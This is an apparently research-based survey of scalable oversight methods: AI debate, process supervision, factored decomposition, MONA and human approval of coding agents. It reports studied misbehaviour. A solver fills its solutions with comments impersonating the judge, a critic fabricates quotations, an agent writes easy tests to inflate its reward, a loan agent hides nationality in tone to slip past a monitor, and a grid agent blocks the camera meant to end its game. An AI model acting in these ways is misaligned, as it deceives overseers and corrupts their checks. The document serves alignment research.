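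In both of these studies the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained theirs to win. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and each debate had four speeches about a QuALITY story. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. It was more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points and did not require correct answers.

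Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much rebuttal mattered. In one comparison, the judge read speeches for both answers, but neither speaker had seen the other's. Most of debate's advantage over a single advocate remained, and therefore came from hearing both sides, which a developer can arrange without making either side wait for the other.

### When the debaters are only more capable

Hiding an article from the judge is a convenient way to make the judge weak, but it is a poor model of the problem debate was meant to solve. A person overseeing a much stronger system may have all the same documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues tested this kind of gap by having GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions in front of a weaker model, Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered alone.

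Kenton and colleagues got mixed results on five tasks of this kind, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than alone. The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself and answered 84% of the questions correctly without a debate. On a sixth task, with questions about images, debate made no significant difference.

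Some of these failures came from the judge, so better debaters would not have fixed them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate does help. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a setup in which the judge heard only the proposer defending its solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. They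 scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Task | Debater and its own accuracy | Judge and its own accuracy | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B, 67.7% | GPT-OSS-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
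| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first row has a range because the result depended on the judge's instructions. The changes for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B could easily be due to chance. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing to add. The judges also became less careful. GPT-OSS-20B had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one.

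This is more a hypothesis than a law, since it rests on only five pairs. It does give developers a cheap test to run before they pay for debates. They can measure whether the critic is a better checker than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Elasky and colleagues also found that judges did just as well without the debate speeches. Leaving them out reduces the number of model calls from about seven (the solution, the critic's initial verdict, four speeches and the judge's decision) to three. Extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second independent advocate instead of a critic did not close the gap.

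In this design, the judge accepts or rejects a single answer rather than choosing between two, so the strong model's accuracy changes only if the system withholds or replaces rejected answers. In the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong answers raises the limit on what extra attempts can achieve in the earlier best-of-N calculations.

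The most recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each side made three arguments of up to 100 words. Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop was not statistically significant.

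Carro and colleagues did not measure Opus 4.5's own accuracy on these claims, so the gap between it and the judges is unknown, but it was probably large for the human judges. Even after a debate, they were right far less often than GPT-5.2 was without one. The comparison is rough because the researchers arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it multiplies the human time per question.

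The gap may also widen as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but all four worked less well as the difference grew.

### Whether the honest side has the advantage

Debate's zero-sum reward encourages honesty only if the judge can tell whether one side has really exposed a lie or is only pretending to. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of extra sampling. Debaters won more often when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. But when a lone advocate argued without an opponent, the judge became less accurate as the advocate became more persuasive.

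Kenton and colleagues also found that every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. But on tasks where the judge could see everything, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. If that holds for stronger models, more capable debaters will not necessarily produce more accurate verdicts.

The advantage may also have come partly from the models' earlier training rather than the debate game. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, which could make them poor liars. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and they chose QuALITY partly because concessions were rarer on that dataset. A concession makes the judge's task easy, but a model trying to deceive the judge wouldn't make one.

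### Using debate only as a training signal

A developer that uses debate only in training pays for it once. If debate adds $1 million to the cost of training a model that later answers a billion questions, it costs a tenth of a cent per question. The judge's accuracy affects what the model learns, but it does not directly limit the accuracy of the model's answers, because the judge's verdict never replaces them.

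*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on competition mathematics. The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A solver, Alice, writes a solution. A critic, Bob, argues against it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. One network learns both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

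| | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained with the judge alone | 72.6% at its peak |
| Model trained with the judge and a critic | 74.7% at its peak |
| Model trained with the correct answers | 77.3% at its peak |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The remaining gap was 2.6 points, far smaller than the gap when the judge's verdict is the final answer. The trained model was 8 points more accurate than its judge.

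The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. Developers need that stability for tasks with no known answers, because they can't tell when to stop training.

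The model took more steps to reach its peak with debate training because only about half of each batch trains the solver, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. When the roles share one network, learning one role may also interfere with learning the other, but using two networks would double the memory.

They also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it. They report that this happened in a concurrent experiment by another group, where the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious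 objections.

Even with the limit, the zero-sum reward did not make Bob honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded and had begun quibbling over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, Bob made up quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored her accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge, but added a third turn to every debate. The game made the solver more accurate even though both sides used tactics that its designers did not want.

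A developer who uses a debate-trained model without an opponent mainly gives up a check on individual answers. The model can still make mistakes, or behave differently on questions unlike those in training, and no opponent will point this out. Users have to trust that what worked in training carries over. So far, the evidence that it does comes from new problems of the same type, in a subject where answers are clearly right or wrong.

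*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a middle course in which the critic keeps running after training but the human judge doesn't. Users can trust an answer as long as the critic raises no objection. This adds one critique per answer, and only disputed answers need further attention. But it requires a critic that stays silent when the answer is right. By the end of his training, Bob objected to nearly everything, so users would have learned very little from his objections.

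### How much work the honest side has to do

These experiments gave both sides equal resources, but in theory the honest side of a debate can need far more computation than the dishonest side. In the prime-counting game, for example, Alice can lie about the number of primes in a range by writing down any figure. To catch her, Bob must know which half of the range she got wrong, so he has to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so this didn't matter in their analysis. For the hardest problems their game covers, the number of steps needed for honest play could grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

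Restricting debate to easier problems does not remove the imbalance. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, of which 99 are true. She may have built the argument so that neither she nor Bob can find the false one in any reasonable time. Bob can be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still lose, because he has to name the faulty claim and has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. It could take exponentially long to refute an argument that Alice produced with little effort. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

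Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to limit this cost. Alice has to write out every step of her work, in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob either accepts the result or points to one step, and a person checks only that step. If the task takes T steps, their theorem guarantees that:

- the honest side needs on the order of T × log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power;
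- the number of human judgments stays constant, however large T is.

For a task of T = 1,000,000 steps, log T is about 20, so the honest side does 20 times the work of solving the problem, give or take a constant factor. Under the second guarantee, a person checking a contract would read the same number of disputed passages whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

People judge the same thing differently, and the guarantee becomes weaker when the protocol allows for this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes the prediction, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

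Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore uses a number K to measure how sensitive the result is to them. If the chance of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the chance of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. The honest side's work grows as K² × T × log T, and the number of human judgments grows as K². If the result is robust, K stays small and the number of human judgments still doesn't depend on T. In the worst case, K is as large as T, and the protocol would need more human judgments than checking every step.

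The constant number of human judgments can also be large. With K = 1, the figures in the published protocol would require about 20 million judgments to settle one dispute, because the judge has to estimate a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. The researchers chose those figures to make the proof work, and their computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. The theorem describes how the required work grows, but it doesn't provide a realistic budget.

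The guarantee also applies only to work that a person could have checked by reading all of it, and it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. It doesn't cover a system that reaches its answers in ways it can't write out step by step.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit of about a million simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is about a million, and then three more bits to check that gate. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. The judge can read so little because Alice writes out a million values, and the analysis again assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

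Neither result helps when Alice's argument rests on claims that nobody can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the researchers who developed doubly-efficient debate, addresses that case. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. Bob, now the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, with rewards in every round.

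In the example with 100 claims, Bob can say that each is 99% likely to be true. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her. Bob can therefore compete with her using about as much computation as she does.

The protocol assumes that true answers have stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 100 claims, each independently 99% likely to be true, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are true. An honest Alice would lose with an argument like that even if every claim in it were true. She has to find a more stable argument, and the theory does not guarantee that every true answer has one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols in which a single prover has to convince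 the judge.

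## Rewarding approved steps instead of final answers

In a debate, the judge rules on answers the debaters have already chosen, while in amplification the overseer carries out or approves the small steps that lead to an answer. Process supervision adds part of that check to ordinary training by rewarding a model for steps that a person or another model judges to be good, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final result.

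In mathematics, process supervision has matched or beaten outcome supervision on accuracy, so its main drawback is the labels and computation it requires. Stricter step checks can lower performance. In a 2023 experiment, a model's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when it had to answer the parts of a question in isolation. Training an agent only on the immediate reward and approval for each action stops it from learning good plans that look bad to the overseer.

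### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and also the trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which human checkers found at least one wrong step.

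The second measure matters because a model can reach the right answer through a false step. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly calculated that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

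For outcome supervision, the model started from five worked examples and trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it trained to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and submitted one, chosen either by majority vote or using a reward model's scores. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model whether all the steps so far are right.

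| Trained on | Chose a solution by | Wrong answers | Trace error | Right answer and no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 83% |

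The last column follows from the two before it. With majority voting, the two kinds of training differed by only 1.2 points in wrong answers but by 8.4 points in trace error. The trace error figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the checkers often disagreed.

Process supervision therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it took more human work. Outcome supervision needs one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem, while a written solution takes hundreds. For the process reward model, annotators also marked the first major mistake in each model-generated solution. The researchers discarded about a fifth of this data as unreliable, which left 1,560 solutions containing 9,856 labelled steps.

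Some of the benefit came without step labels. The outcome reward model's predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a network to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. When they trained a model using this reward model instead of final answers directly, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that mathematics may be unusual because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks, a bad step can lead to a good rating, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

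A reward model also lets the system decline a problem when its best solution scores badly. Declining 30% of problems cut the error rate on the rest to about a fifth of its original level for the model trained on human solutions, and to about a third for the one trained on final answers.

The version closest to amplification treated every step as a separate task. The model proposed 96 possible next steps, the process reward model picked one, and the model continued from there. It then trained to imitate the solutions it had built this way. This kind of loop is called expert iteration, and Christiano and colleagues describe amplification as closely related to it. The stepwise version got 12.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for a version that searched over whole solutions using the outcome reward model. With 1,319 test problems, that difference could easily be chance. The comparison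 also doesn't isolate the effect of step approval, because the process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model.

### A negative tax in mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) reports a larger comparison at OpenAI, using models built from GPT-4 and the harder problems in the MATH dataset. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and a process reward model learned to predict those labels. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. A solution with ten steps, each 99% likely to be correct, scores about 0.90. If one step drops to 30%, the score falls to about 0.27.

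A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%.

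OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described these results as a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", which could encourage developers to adopt the method. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far they would extend beyond mathematics.

The comparison behind the 5.8-point gain was not quite even. The process reward model learned from 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, many of them chosen because they were wrong but convincing. The outcome reward model learned from a different set of solutions, about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model trained on identical solutions, with the large process reward model replacing the human labellers. Process supervision did better with every amount of data, partly because checking only final answers gives full credit to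 solutions that are right by luck. When the large reward model was used instead to label whole solutions as sound or unsound, outcome supervision improved noticeably but still did worse than process supervision.

The experiment also left out the stage of training where a tax would be most likely to appear. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to rank finished solutions, and never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. The LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* makes the related objection that the experiments measured capability gains and supported the safety benefit only by analogy.

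At ten seconds each, the 800,000 labels would take about 2,200 hours, while a program can check final answers with almost no human labour. Showing labellers the most convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful in the smaller experiment. Labelling steps takes much more work than judging final answers only when there is an answer key. Without one, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, so marking the first wrong step takes little more work than judging the whole solution. Amplification was meant for tasks without answer keys, where process supervision might add almost no labelling work.

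### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. A calculation has lines, but a paragraph that weighs two readings of a question has no obvious divisions.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and people couldn't label enough of them.
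- Models learn to exploit a learned grader, which is costly to retrain.

DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because when a grader only ranks solutions, no one has optimised them to fool it. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

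Later papers describe similar problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks of the grader without reasoning any better, and proposes using a verifier to control when the step scores count. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe step scores as noisy and hard to evaluate, and note that recent tests of process reward models check only whether they can find the first wrong step, the same task DeepMind's annotators did in 2022.

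### Cheaper labels and what they leave out

Developers have cut the cost of labelling steps by replacing human labellers with programs. A program can take a partial solution, have a model complete it many times, and label the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) names OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd as systems that produce labels this way. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions, all generated before the model is released.

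Unlike human labels, these labels record whether a step tends to lead to a right answer, and nobody has to understand or approve the step. A model trained on them gets more detailed feedback, which may well improve its accuracy, but its training no longer includes the process check that amplification was meant to provide. Replacing human labels this way is even more tempting for agents that act in the world. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so developers estimate it from the eventual outcome.

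*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead replaces the learned grader with a program. Each operation in the model's plan has a declared input type and output type, and the program checks that the operations fit together. This needs no step labels, and persuasive wording can't affect it. But the program checks only what the declarations specify. If a step is supposed to return a date, the program will catch it returning a name, but not the wrong date.

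Most of the research still concerns mathematics and other formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* extends process rewards to systems that look up documents as they reason. Its grader must judge whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. The grader also writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, which takes more computation than producing a single score.

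### Grading whole proofs

By November 2025, DeepSeek was again training models on a learned judgment of their reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer for a program to check. Their method doesn't require defining a step, because a verifier reads the whole proof. It lists any problems and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

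The verifier first trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored, and its reward depended on how close its scores were to theirs. It could still earn a reward for inventing flaws in a bad proof, as long as it gave the right score. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When the reward included this check, the second checker's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

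The proof writer then had to evaluate its own work. If both parts are in the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assigned score) × (quality of its self-evaluation).

A correct proof that the model correctly rates as sound receives a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if the model accurately describes the flaws and rates the proof 0, but nothing if the model claims the proof is correct. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

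The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The scores don't measure the tax, because there is no equivalent model trained only on final answers for comparison. But they show that rewarding sound reasoning can produce a very capable model.

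The system used a lot of computation on hard problems. It began each one with 64 proofs and checked each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. In each later round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and wrote 512 revised proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also got 64 checks, a problem that took all 16 rounds would require about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks.

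Human checking shrank during training. As the proofs got harder, mathematicians took longer to label them, so the researchers had the verifier produce several critiques for people to review. They then automated the review. A proof received the lowest score any critique gave it if enough critiques gave that score and a majority of second-level checks confirmed each of them. If no critique held up, the proof received full marks. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

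This is a process check, but by the end the overseer is no weaker than the system it oversees. The proof writer started from the verifier's weights, and in the final system a single model both writes and verifies proofs. Humans contributed the early labels, the grading rules, the spot checks and the marking of competition results. If the writer and the verifier shared a blind spot, more checks by the same model would probably not reveal it.

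### Answering subquestions in isolation

Amplification also splits up the question. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured what is lost when a model does all the work. They tested an Anthropic model from the time of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of general knowledge, science and reasoning.

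A model can work out whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore in any of three ways. With ordinary chain of thought, it reasons in one continuous text and then answers. In a looser kind of decomposition, it still writes a single text, but as a series of subquestions and answers. In the strict kind, called factored decomposition, the model lists the subquestions, and separate copies of it answer each one without seeing the original question. One copy gives the year The Shins formed (1996) and another gives the year Paramore did (2004). The model then uses those replies to answer the original question.

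The separation is meant to make the written reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it, and having the user suggest a wrong answer. If the reasoning determines the answer, the first two changes should affect the answer, but the suggestion shouldn't, because the reasoning never mentions it.

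| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought, and by between 3.4 and 5.3 points on the individual tests. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again without getting an answer. It was still 2.1 points more accurate than when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning.

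The loss depends on whether the prompt is clean. When the user suggests a wrong answer, isolated subquestions would be about 8 points more accurate than chain of thought (72.6% against 64.7%, found by subtracting the last row of the table from the first). The copies that answer the subquestions don't see the suggestion, so it can sway only the stages that see the original question.

The method also takes more computation. In the example about the bands, the model runs once to list the subquestions, twice to answer them, once to decide that it needs no more, and once to give the final answer. That makes five runs, compared with two for chain of thought. Factored decomposition needs the extra runs for every question, whereas amplification would need them only in training.

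Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, which had no special training in decomposing questions, and thought such training might reduce the accuracy lost by isolating subquestions. Yu and colleagues later trained a model to reason faithfully and readably, without losing accuracy. But their model reasoned in a single text, so the result doesn't show whether training could recover the accuracy lost through isolation.

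### Looking only one step ahead

Rewarding each step doesn't guarantee that a model will learn only steps the overseer approves of. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole sequence of actions, so an agent may accept a slightly worse score on one step to set up a much larger reward later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the designer wouldn't want the result. Their remedy, also called MONA, was myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

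Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards after successive actions. When an ordinary agent chooses its first action, training favours whatever gives the largest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each action is useful.

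In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model turned a programming problem into ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the first model's own tests it passed. If the problem were to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, ten correct tests could all use triangles that do, and a program that always answers "true" would pass them all.

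Under ordinary training, the test-writing step also got credit when the agent's code later passed the tests, so the agent learned to write easy ones. Under MONA, that step got credit only for the grade given to the tests. The same grading and reward scheme applied to both agents. The ordinary agent had the higher measured reward, so by the developer's own measure MONA reduced performance. But MONA improved performance on the task the developer cared about, since the MONA agent's code did much better on a separate set of thorough tests.

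The second experiment had the agent summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and warned about the "extremely low margin" of an English applicant with identical figures. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality flagged almost none of the summaries. The MONA agent scored lower, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

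The third test was a simple grid game in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one block so that it could push both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the task reliably, but when it looked too far ahead, it began blocking the camera again. Even with large errors, the agent did well without hacking at some intermediate distance.

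Approval has to come from predicting a step's results rather than observing them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent learned to sway that copy with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues exclude step labels based on how often a model's completions succeed, because these have the same weakness.

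### Good plans that look bad

MONA loses performance when the overseer underrates a good plan. The standard example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned to play it. These made-up values show the problem:

| Plan | Later reward as measured | Overseer's approval | True value |
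|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strange plan that works | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Strange plan that tampers with the measurement | 10 | 2 | 0 |

MONA favours the familiar plan over either strange plan. This loses 5 points of true value if the strange plan works and gains 5 if the strange plan is tampering. Ordinary training favours the strange plan in both cases. The overseer can't tell the two strange plans apart, so the choice of method depends on how common each is and how much harm the tampering could do. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking.

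The overseer doesn't need to be able to carry out the plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, and that the agent behaves optimally if approval equals what the best possible agent would earn. The agent's performance therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge actions, and people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised.

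Checking steps works well in mathematics because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, and judging a step is easier than solving the problem. It works less well in chip design because developers can measure a layout's area and power consumption directly, and, as Uesato and colleagues point out, approving the individual design choices would take detailed expert knowledge. When a measurement covers everything that matters, rewarding the outcome takes less work and lets the system find designs that no expert would have approved.

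The rules for labelling steps can also lower the limit. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes a process reward model for several subjects. Its labelling instructions count a step as bad if checking it would take detailed calculations or obscure references, even if the step is correct. A rule like this keeps the reasoning easy to check but penalises a model for correct work that a reader would find difficult.

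Choosing the size of a step involves a similar compromise. MONA does not protect against cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable system, that step may be short, so the overseer would have to approve many more steps.

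A developer can raise the limit by spending more on approval. The agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, though this also gives it a chance to mislead. Because approvals are needed only in training, the overseer could also commission a research team or open a prediction market, where people bet on how well an action will turn out. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet that the agent would score well. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

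## Human approval while the system is running

Process supervision and MONA need an overseer's judgment only during training, so that effort is spread over more answers as people use the model more. If a person has to approve an agent's actions while it works, approval adds overhead to every task, mostly in time. Running several agents at once lets some work while others wait for approval, but reviewing them all uses up the reviewer's hours.

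Most of the evidence comes from coding agents and suggests that many approvals offer little protection. In a large experiment by Anthropic, people caught fewer than one in seven planted dangerous commands. Carefully checking a random sample of steps takes far less time but offers almost no protection against a single irreversible mistake.

### The cost of waiting

If an agent works for a minutes and then waits h minutes for approval, it is active for

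a / (a + h)

of the time. An agent that works for 5 minutes and waits 10 is active for 5/15, or a third, of the time. A task that needs an hour of work takes three hours and 12 approvals. The agent uses almost no computation while it waits, so Leike's measure of extra inference computation would miss this tax completely.

Speeding up the agent saves little time. If it worked twice as fast, it would reach each approval in 2.5 minutes but still wait 10 minutes for a response. Each cycle would take 12.5 minutes instead of 15, a saving of one sixth, and the agent would be active for only a fifth of the time. As models improve, waiting therefore takes up a growing share of the time unless people let them do more between approvals.

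Coding agents can stop often to ask for approval. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, the company's coding agent by default asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), so a user could not start a large task and walk away. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic study of how people use the agent. If each turn ended in a request, the agent would be active half the time if the user took 45 seconds to answer, and 7% of the time if the user took 10 minutes. These are worst cases, because many turns end when the agent has finished.

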